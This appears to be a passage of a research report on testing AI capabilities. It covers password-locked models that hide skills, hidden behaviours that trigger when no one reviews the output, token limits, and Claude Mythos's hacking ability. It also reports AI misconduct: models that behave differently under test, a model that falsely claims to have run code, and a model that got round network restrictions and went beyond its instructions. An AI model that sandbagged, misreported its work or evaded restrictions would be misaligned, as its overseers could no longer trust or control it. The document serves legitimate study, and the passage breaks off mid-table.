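Testers can improve a model's performance in many ways without building a new one. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions prompts that break a task into steps, internet access, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another. Researchers tend to report the gains from these methods on different tests, so the gains are hard to compare. Ten more points on a maths exam may represent more or less progress than ten more on a general-knowledge quiz.

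Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is how many times more computation a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
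2. Measure the performance p* of the same model with the new technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain from fine-tuning was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. The table gives some of their other estimates.

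| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Producing 100 answers and submitting the one a checking model rates highest | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
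| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Someone who cannot afford to train a leading model may therefore be able to improve one.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they are more confident in the overall pattern than in any single estimate. Many of the numbers come from the papers that introduced each technique, and those researchers had reason to choose tests on which it did well. The gains are also often narrower than those from more training, which tends to help with most tasks. A calculator, for example, helps with little besides arithmetic.

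The figures also don't show how much today's tests miss. Developers now train many models to reason step by step before answering, so a tester gets some of these gains without extra work. The remaining gap depends partly on who is using the model. AISI points out that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

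*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tests how well fine-tuning elicits a model's capabilities. Under the paper's definitions, a model *exhibits* a capability if it answers a representative set of questions well, and *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste a French dictionary into the prompt.

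These definitions make it hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because nobody can try every prompt. Researchers also knew of few natural cases to study, so Greenblatt and colleagues created their own. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise.

The main experiments tested models with about 7 billion weights on four tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining a mistake in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers fine-tuned the locked models on good answers without using the password, then compared the results with what the models could do when given the password.

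On the tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a whole program gives a model more to learn from than a single letter and is harder to memorise. On the task of explaining mistakes, fine-tuning on reference answers never recovered all of the hidden performance. The researchers had created that ability with a further kind of training, which had probably made the model better than the reference answers could.

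Examples in one subject could also unlock ability in another. Fine-tuning on one area of maths recovered performance in the others, and examples from either code or maths helped with both. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password. It could help in testing for dangerous abilities, because a tester may not have good examples of a cyberattack or may not want to write them. But Greenblatt and colleagues did not try it on dangerous tasks.

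When the researchers used poorer examples, answers from the less capable Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their full hidden ability, even with more examples. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of an Anthropic test of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier version of Claude.

Testers without good examples can instead have a model make many attempts, grade them, and train the model to repeat what led to the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining mistakes. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to learn from.

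One version of the method used 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 in all. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would produce about six successes in the first round, which training could then reinforce. If the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, it has a 3% chance of producing even one success in the whole experiment, so training would probably have nothing to reinforce.

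The results are reassuring about abilities that people already have. A company worried about a particular kind of hacking can hire specialists to write a few good examples. If the model has the skill but the company's prompting hasn't revealed it, fine-tuning on those examples will probably bring out most of it.

These results are less reassuring for a model that is better than anyone available to write the examples. Human examples would then resemble those from Llama 7B, good enough to raise the score but not to show the model's full ability. Testers could still reward successes they can recognise, such as a program passing its tests, but only if the model already succeeds sometimes. This is already a practical concern, since Bengio and colleagues report that leading models match or exceed experts on tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects.

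Abilities that are hidden naturally may also be harder to recover than locked ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do the hidden tasks well, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a small artificial task, fine-tuning eventually unlocked models that had learned the lock from the start of training, but it took two to four times as many examples as for models that learned the lock later. The researchers also did not study models trained to resist fine-tuning, which a company might use to hide something from an auditor.

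### Uncovering an ability or teaching it

Greenblatt and colleagues knew the abilities were there before they started fine-tuning. A tester working with an ordinary model doesn't know whether an ability is already there. If the model becomes good at a task after training on 500 examples, the training may have uncovered an existing skill or taught a new one. Snell and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when they used fine-tuning to predict what larger models could do. Which of these happened affects the risk, because someone with few resources may be able to uncover an ability they couldn't teach.

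Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose telling the two apart by how much information a model has to absorb from the examples. Just before the model trains on each example, they record the probability p that it gives to the right answer and convert this into a cost of −log₂ p bits. An answer with a probability of one in two costs 1 bit, and an answer with a probability of one in 64 costs 6 bits. The excess description length is

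EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the cost of the answer to example i, n is the number of examples, and L is the average cost of a new answer once training has finished.

Suppose two hypothetical models, A and B, both start at 6 bits per answer and finish at 1 bit after 100 examples. Model A drops to 1 bit after a single example, so its answers take 105 bits in total and its EDL is 5. Model B stays at 6 bits for 50 examples before it drops, so its answers take 350 bits in total and its EDL is 250. A tester who compared their scores only before and after training would see no difference. But model B absorbed 50 times as much information, which suggests that it was learning something new.

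The framework also helps explain why a single example can be enough. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?" A model that can already add may need only one example to show which kind of answer the tester wants.

Donoway and colleagues expect each extra example to add less information than the one before when fine-tuning uncovers an ability the model already has. When fine-tuning teaches a new ability, the information per example may rise at first, because the model has to see several parts of the skill before it can combine them. They preview experiments that fit this pattern in models with up to 14 billion weights. In one experiment, teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in advance cut the information it later needed for a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100.

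An overseer could not yet use this measure to determine a danger level. The measure depends on the training method, so comparisons are fair only when the method stays the same. A model that is only learning how to format its answers can distort the early part of the pattern. The theory also covers learning from examples but not learning from rewards, which testers would need most when nobody can write good examples.

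In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to things a model can certainly do but rarely does. They fine-tune only a small, randomly chosen share of the weights that training would normally adjust. With so few weights able to change, a model that already has a behaviour should start showing it more easily than one that has to learn it.

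Kane and colleagues trained five models that each misbehaved in one way when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from versions without the hidden behaviour, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights told all five apart from those versions. The fine-tuning examples did not contain the triggering prompt, so an auditor would not need to know it.

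The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. After Kane and colleagues fine-tuned 5% of the weights, this behaviour reached 64% of its level under full fine-tuning. Angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs stayed at zero. Another group's large search for revealing prompts had also found the false claims about code but neither of the other two behaviours.

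The share of weights has to be about right, because with too few the model learns nothing and with too many every model learns the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit. They studied behaviours, so the method may not work as well for hidden skills. Like Snell and colleagues' method, it also needs examples of something the auditor already suspects.

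### Raising the token limit

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on each task, which keeps costs down and makes results easier to compare. In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), AISI described what happened when it raised these limits. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

The study ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public tests covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. It also used AISI's existing results from hacking tests on a different set of models. Each model made several separate attempts at every task. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model summarised its earlier work and continued. It could also submit new answers, and in half of the attempts on the public tests it was told whether each answer was right.

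The researchers then plotted the share of tasks solved against the number of tokens used. If this curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%. Raising it from 1 million to 5 million improved performance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, by about 22%. In a set of 71 hacking tasks, models solved about 8% only after using more than 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million.

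How much of this a published score misses depends on how generous the usual limit already is. McFadyen and colleagues compared their results with the limits that other testers typically use:

| Test | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
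| TerminalBench (tasks using typed commands) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the software tests improve little here because some testers already allow many millions of tokens. The larger gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. Readers often can't make this comparison themselves. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for details of how others had run these tests, and 42 did not give a token limit.

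Newer models generally gained more from higher limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, explains that extra tokens rarely made much difference until late 2025, because many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes and soon stopped making progress. The same test with the same limit can therefore miss little ability in one generation of models but a lot in the next.

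McFadyen and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Savings in tokens were less consistent. But AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### Why limits cut off the hardest tasks first

AISI measures hacking ability by an *80% time horizon*, the length of task that a model has an 80% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need. AISI estimated a horizon of about 2 hours for the leading models when they had 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when they had 50 million. An overseer who planned to act once models could handle a full working day of hacking would have acted on the second estimate but not the first.

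The token limit also affects estimates of progress. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every eight months at the lower limit, a trend 60% steeper would double them every five months, and after two years they would have grown about 28-fold instead of eightfold. AISI's earlier estimate, a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, used the lower limit.

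Low limits have this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens that any model had needed for a task with the time the task would take a person, using its own hacking tasks and software tasks from METR, an American testing organisation. The results roughly followed the rule

tokens needed ≈ c × Tᵇ,

where T is the human time, c is a constant and b is between about 0.7 and 1.

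For simplicity, suppose b is 1 and each minute of human work requires 50,000 tokens. A model needs 1 million tokens for a 20-minute task, so a limit of 2.5 million doesn't affect it. But the same limit stops the model on any task longer than 50 minutes, even if it could have finished with more tokens. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the cut-off rises to almost 17 hours. The low limit doesn't change scores on short tasks, but it makes the model fail every long task, and those failures look the same as failures caused by a lack of skill.

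AISI saw this in a test called The Last Ones, in which a model has to break into a simulated company network and steal data. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Tokens are only one of the obstacles. If they were the only one, the rule implies that a budget 20 times larger would extend the time horizon at least 20-fold, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. Models presumably also fail long tasks because of things like an early mistake that they never correct. AISI adds that individual tasks varied a lot around the trend, that the time a task takes humans is an imperfect guide to its difficulty, and that it has checked the rule only for hacking and software.

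Raising the token limit until the success rate stops improving soon becomes expensive. In the earlier study, each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If the same pattern continued, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. The 50-million limit was affordable, at an average of about $10 per attempt, although a full assessment needs many tasks and repeated attempts. A test that stops at 50 million tokens may still miss what a well-funded attacker could do.

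### Where more computation helps less

On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual limit of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack. A model giving medical advice in a conversation has no comparable way to check its advice.

The models may not have reached their full ability even at this plateau. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget between ten separate attempts and counted a question as a success if any attempt succeeded, the average success rate on HealthBench rose from 50% to 78%. A user would benefit from this only if they could recognise the best of the ten answers, which a doctor might manage but a patient might not.

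The same problem affects some of the other gains. The main curves count a task as solved once any submission is correct, and in half of the attempts on the public tests the model was told when it had succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback increased the benefit of trying again from about 9 points to 25. Someone asking an open scientific question usually doesn't get such feedback, so the higher score overstates what that person could get from the model. An attacker trying to break into a computer does get similar feedback, because the attack either works or fails.

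Other studies also find that the value of extra computation depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that larger budgets helped AI agents with hacking tasks but did not meaningfully help with defensive security tasks. A tester who tried only the defensive tasks could wrongly conclude that a small budget was enough for both. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes two smaller models whose accuracy on competition maths problems peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. Testers therefore need results at several limits, because the highest does not always give the best score.

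### When tests overstate ability

Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for the broader problem that a model's results in pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. One reason is that tests leave out many of the complications of real work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly notes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and the real tasks they complete reliably.

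A test can overstate a model's usefulness and understate its danger at the same time. A hospital needs answers that are right nearly every time, so the best of many attempts would make the model look more useful than it is. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, so the average of a few short attempts would make the model look less dangerous than it is. Before choosing how to score the test, an overseer has to decide whether the harm in question depends on reliability or on a single success.

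Bengio and colleagues also report that some models can tell a test from real use and may behave differently when tested, which could leave dangerous abilities undetected. A higher token limit would not necessarily correct for this. Fine-tuning on good examples might, since it recovered most of the ability that Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to hide.

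## Claude Mythos Preview: hacking skill from general coding training

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reports that it produced a dangerous ability without setting out to, unlike the researchers who trained abilities into models and locked them behind passwords. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find flaws in widely used software and use them to break in. Through an effort called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before other people had similar models.

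Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills. They attribute the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy (the ability to work without help), and say the same improvements make a model better at both repairing and attacking software. If so, the hacking skill was a by-product, like the toxic molecules of 2021, except that Anthropic was already testing its models for it.

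### From finding flaws to exploiting them

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An *exploit* is a way to use it, for example to run the attacker's commands on someone else's computer. An attacker needs both, so if a model can find flaws but can't exploit them, a human expert still has to do much of the work.

In March 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6, its leading public model, as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". The evidence came from a number of flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Mozilla's web browser, Firefox, and that Mozilla then fixed. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for those flaws in the old version, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in another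 29 attempts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the Mythos Preview announcement, describes the test as 250 attempts, which would make the success rate about 72%. It also reports that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. The 181 exploits therefore show how reliably the model could pick out and use a promising flaw, not how many different flaws it could exploit. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. The test also left out some of the browser's defences, so an attacker would have more to overcome on a real user's computer.

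Anthropic also tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects, with roughly 7,000 points at which a model can try to make the software fail. It grades the worst failure on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of what the program does next. Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6:

| Severity | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
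|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Level 5 | 0 | 10 |

Minor failures slightly more than doubled, while complete takeovers rose from zero to ten. Ten cases out of 7,000 would raise an average success rate by only about 0.14 percentage points.

The model also found thousands of previously unknown flaws in real software. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This matters for whether the capability is dangerous, because many would-be attackers lack expertise.

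Outsiders could not check most of these claims in April. Software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published digital fingerprints of some of its reports so that readers can later confirm it had them at the time. Hired experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

Anthropic staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. The March remark about Opus 4.6 therefore described a model that was no longer the company's best. In the terms of nuclear inspection, the public account was correct but not complete.

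### Independent tests in Britain

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provides evidence from outside Anthropic. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the hardest of AISI's short hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

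The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

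Mythos Preview failed to complete another simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way. Within weeks, AISI had results for a newer *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved at a different point in its development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the AISI results that Shah (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

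### Why the model looked level with a rival

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of hacking tests and had been released without disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes the similar scores to two problems with the tests.

First, some testers had used the early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. Epoch AI identifies this April version as the one that completed Cooling Tower, so AISI's first results apparently came from a weaker model than the one the partners already had. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so a reader comparing published scores could easily have missed the difference.

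The other problem was saturation, where models score too high on a test for it to tell them apart. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, in every attempt. Opus 4.6 had also scored 100%, even though it had written only two working Firefox exploits to Mythos Preview's 181. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that Cybench is no longer informative enough about leading models.

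A test can also reach its limit below 100%. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw, and it suspects that other faults in the test leave even less room for improvement. The rise from 67% for Opus 4.6 to 83% for Mythos Preview may therefore understate the progress. Anthropic later dropped CyberGym as saturated.

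Epoch AI dealt with this by combining about fifteen tests into a cyber index. Indexes of this kind estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test on a single scale. In a simple version, a model with ability θ gets the following score on a test of difficulty d:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − θ)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. Two hypothetical models with abilities of 4 and 6 would score 98.2% and 99.8% on a test of difficulty 0, a gap that a few badly worded questions could hide. On a test of difficulty 5, the same two-point difference in ability would produce scores of 27% and 73%.

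Harder tests did not exist when Anthropic announced the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report that no public test of exploit-writing was difficult enough at the time. Two new ones appeared over the following weeks:

- **ExploitBench** uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious result on 21 of them. The only other model on the leaderboard to manage this did so on two, with the help of private software.
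- **ExploitGym** uses 898 flaws in a wider range of software. With two hours per task and some defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

Anthropic ran its own models on both tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all contributed to ExploitGym. The ExploitBench academics checked Anthropic's results and transcripts.

With these tests included, Epoch AI's index put the April version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, which would have reached that level in about November 2026. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain, but Mythos Preview also scored higher on the harder tests themselves.

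The index has weaknesses. Much of the jump comes from four groups of tests, including one that Anthropic created, and Epoch AI had to estimate the highest achievable score on some of them. It assumed that 65% of the ExploitGym tasks were possible, based on the creators' estimate of 60% to 70%, though any assumed share of 50% or more gave similar results. The index also mostly measures how well models write exploits, so it can't be used to determine how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws.

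### How much of the surge came from spending

Project Glasswing seemed to show a leap in finding flaws too. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded in their software. The total was 2.42 times its 2025 level in April and 3.62 times in May.

But these organisations had also started searching much harder for flaws. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. A company that searches several times as much code will probably find more flaws even if its tools haven't improved. We can't tell from the totals how much of the increase came from more searching and how much from the model's skill, because both changed at once.

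There is some evidence that earlier models could already have found many of the flaws. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

Mythos Preview's best-known disappointing result came from curl, a widely used library for transferring data, where it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found issues to a more advanced degree than earlier tools. His assessment is useful because he has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, but curl is among the most heavily checked software in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. If those tools had found nearly everything that current models can find, curl was a saturated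 test, and even a much better model would have found little.

Glasswing partners were more enthusiastic. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI notes that the partners had received free credits and so were not neutral.

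A fairer comparison would give old and new models the same software to search. The closest to this is a later version of Anthropic's open-source test. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases on that version, and Claude Opus 4.8, a public model, did so in 61.5%. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, gives Opus 4.8 a success rate of 38.5%. The two figures for Opus 4.8 add up to 100%, so one of them may be its failure rate. With either figure, Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is much smaller than its advantage in exploiting them.

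Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit-writing, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is unclear. The model raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. This saves time for the people who read the reports, and may matter a good deal in practice even if the model finds few flaws that others would have missed.

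### Whether anyone trained the skill

Claude Mythos Preview's general scores also rose, as we would expect if its hacking skill came from general progress. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the model scored 94.6% on graduate-level science questions. It scored 82.0% on a test of working with typed commands, 16.6 points more than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also combines hundreds of tests into an index of general ability. The system card for Mythos Preview compares the index's rate of improvement before and after a chosen date. The later rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date. According to the card, few tests were hard enough to place the model precisely. Even so, its general scores rose, unlike in the sparse parity experiments, where scores stayed flat while the ability grew. The general scores showed that the model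 was much better overall, but not that it had gone from almost never writing a working exploit to doing so routinely.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that general progress explains why hacking improved enormously, programming substantially and most other skills less. In Millidge's experience, a spike in one skill usually comes from reinforcement learning aimed at that skill. Hacking would suit this method because there is plenty of free software to practise on, and it is much easier for a computer to check whether an attack worked than to devise one. Anthropic had also built hacking exercises for its safety tests and could have converted those exercises into training tasks.

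Millidge calls this highly speculative and claims no inside information. The argument shows that Anthropic could have trained the skill directly and that this would probably have worked, but not that the company did so. Some of the unevenness may also come from the scoring, because a working exploit, like the five-digit answer, needs many steps to go right.

Anthropic's next models provide better evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company "intentionally avoided" training both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on hacking tasks. The system card for Opus 5, dated July 2026, compares them with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview:

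| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Complete takeovers in the open-source test | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 wrote six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic kept hacking tasks out of both models' training. If the company's description is accurate, general training can produce a great deal of hacking skill, which makes Anthropic's explanation for Mythos Preview plausible.

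Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many general tests and was almost as good at finding flaws, yet it wrote far fewer exploits. General ability, at least as those tests measure it, therefore cannot fully explain skill at writing exploits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the difference partly to the decision to avoid training Opus 5 on hacking. That would suggest that Mythos 5 had some such training, but the models may also differ in other ways, such as size. It also would not show whether Mythos Preview, a different model, was trained on hacking.

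Anthropic says it did not *explicitly* train the model to hack, but it may still have included security problems among its ordinary programming tasks. The model may also have practised by accident. During training, it occasionally got round network restrictions to find a shortcut, and the training process may have rewarded it for the result. In that case, the skill would still be a by-product, but partly of poorly secured training tasks.

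Anthropic describes its training data only in general terms, so outsiders cannot measure how much each of these contributed. The evidence from Opus 5 supports the claim that a substantial part of the skill was a by-product, but not that all of it was.

### Later models and wider access

Anthropic did not restrict this level of ability for long. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5, released at the same time, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs in AISI's tests, with effects on real organisations.

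Opus 5, a cheaper model that Anthropic released to the public in July, has similar attacking ability. AISI tested early checkpoints and judged that Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were about equally capable of attacking small networks with weak security. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. Its safeguards let users search source code for flaws but block them from generating exploits.

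The restricted models kept improving. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September, was available only to vetted partners. Anthropic found that it matched or beat Mythos 5 on the company's hacking tests and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of them. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 followed in November and was better still at finding vulnerabilities.

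Testers have had to keep replacing their tests. AISI built a new simulation, Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but adds basic defences such as antivirus software. By July no model had completed it, but Opus 5 had reached step 22 of 23.

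## Safety research that also raises general capability

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came at least partly from general training. Work with other goals, including making AI safer, can raise general ability as a by-product. An outsider following such work would see a reassuring aim and rising safety scores, and could easily miss that the models were also getting better at causing harm.

### The dispute over human feedback

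The best-known disputed case is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People pick the better of a model's answers. Developers train a separate *reward model* to predict those choices, then train the original model to give answers the reward model rates highly.

OpenAI researchers began this work in 2017 as a contribution to *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They hoped it would lead to progress on harder problems, such as supervising AI whose work people can't easily judge. By 2019 they had used it on language models, and in 2022 it became part of ChatGPT.

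Critics within the AI safety community argue that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models, and that ChatGPT's success then drew billions of dollars into AI and set off a race between Microsoft and Google. They add that few companies without ties to the original researchers had adopted RLHF before ChatGPT, so the method might have arrived much later without them. Nielsen (2025) argues more broadly in *ASI existential risk* that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

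Researchers who developed RLHF reply that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. They think ChatGPT stood out because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how much models had improved. They argue that without RLHF, people would have underestimated the models for longer and faced a more abrupt change later. On this view, RLHF was partly elicitation, meaning that it made existing abilities easier to use.

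The evidence on both sides is thin. One of the developers saw only modest differences between OpenAI models trained with and without RLHF. Critics point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly towards users in 2023, but they were guessing that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. With no way to measure how much ChatGPT's release had sped up the arrival of advanced AI, a developer guessed one to four weeks and a critic guessed eight to sixteen.

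### Measuring the overlap

Nobody can rerun history without RLHF, but researchers can check whether a safety test measures anything beyond general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this for language models using a method with four steps:

1. Give many models the same capability tests. The study used 12, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Put the results on a common scale. Let zᵢⱼ be the number of standard deviations by which model i beats the average on test j.
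3. Find the weights w that make the weighted total vary as much as possible between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Statisticians call this total the *first principal component*. It gives each model a capability score, cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂.
4. Rank the models by capability score and again by safety score, with higher meaning safer, and compare the two rankings.

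The comparison uses *Spearman's correlation*. If no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100%, opposite rankings give −100%, and unrelated rankings give about 0%.

In this invented example, five models take two capability tests, in mathematics and reading, and two safety tests. One safety test covers popular misconceptions, and the other measures whether the model refuses disguised requests for harmful help.

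| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capability score | Misconceptions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
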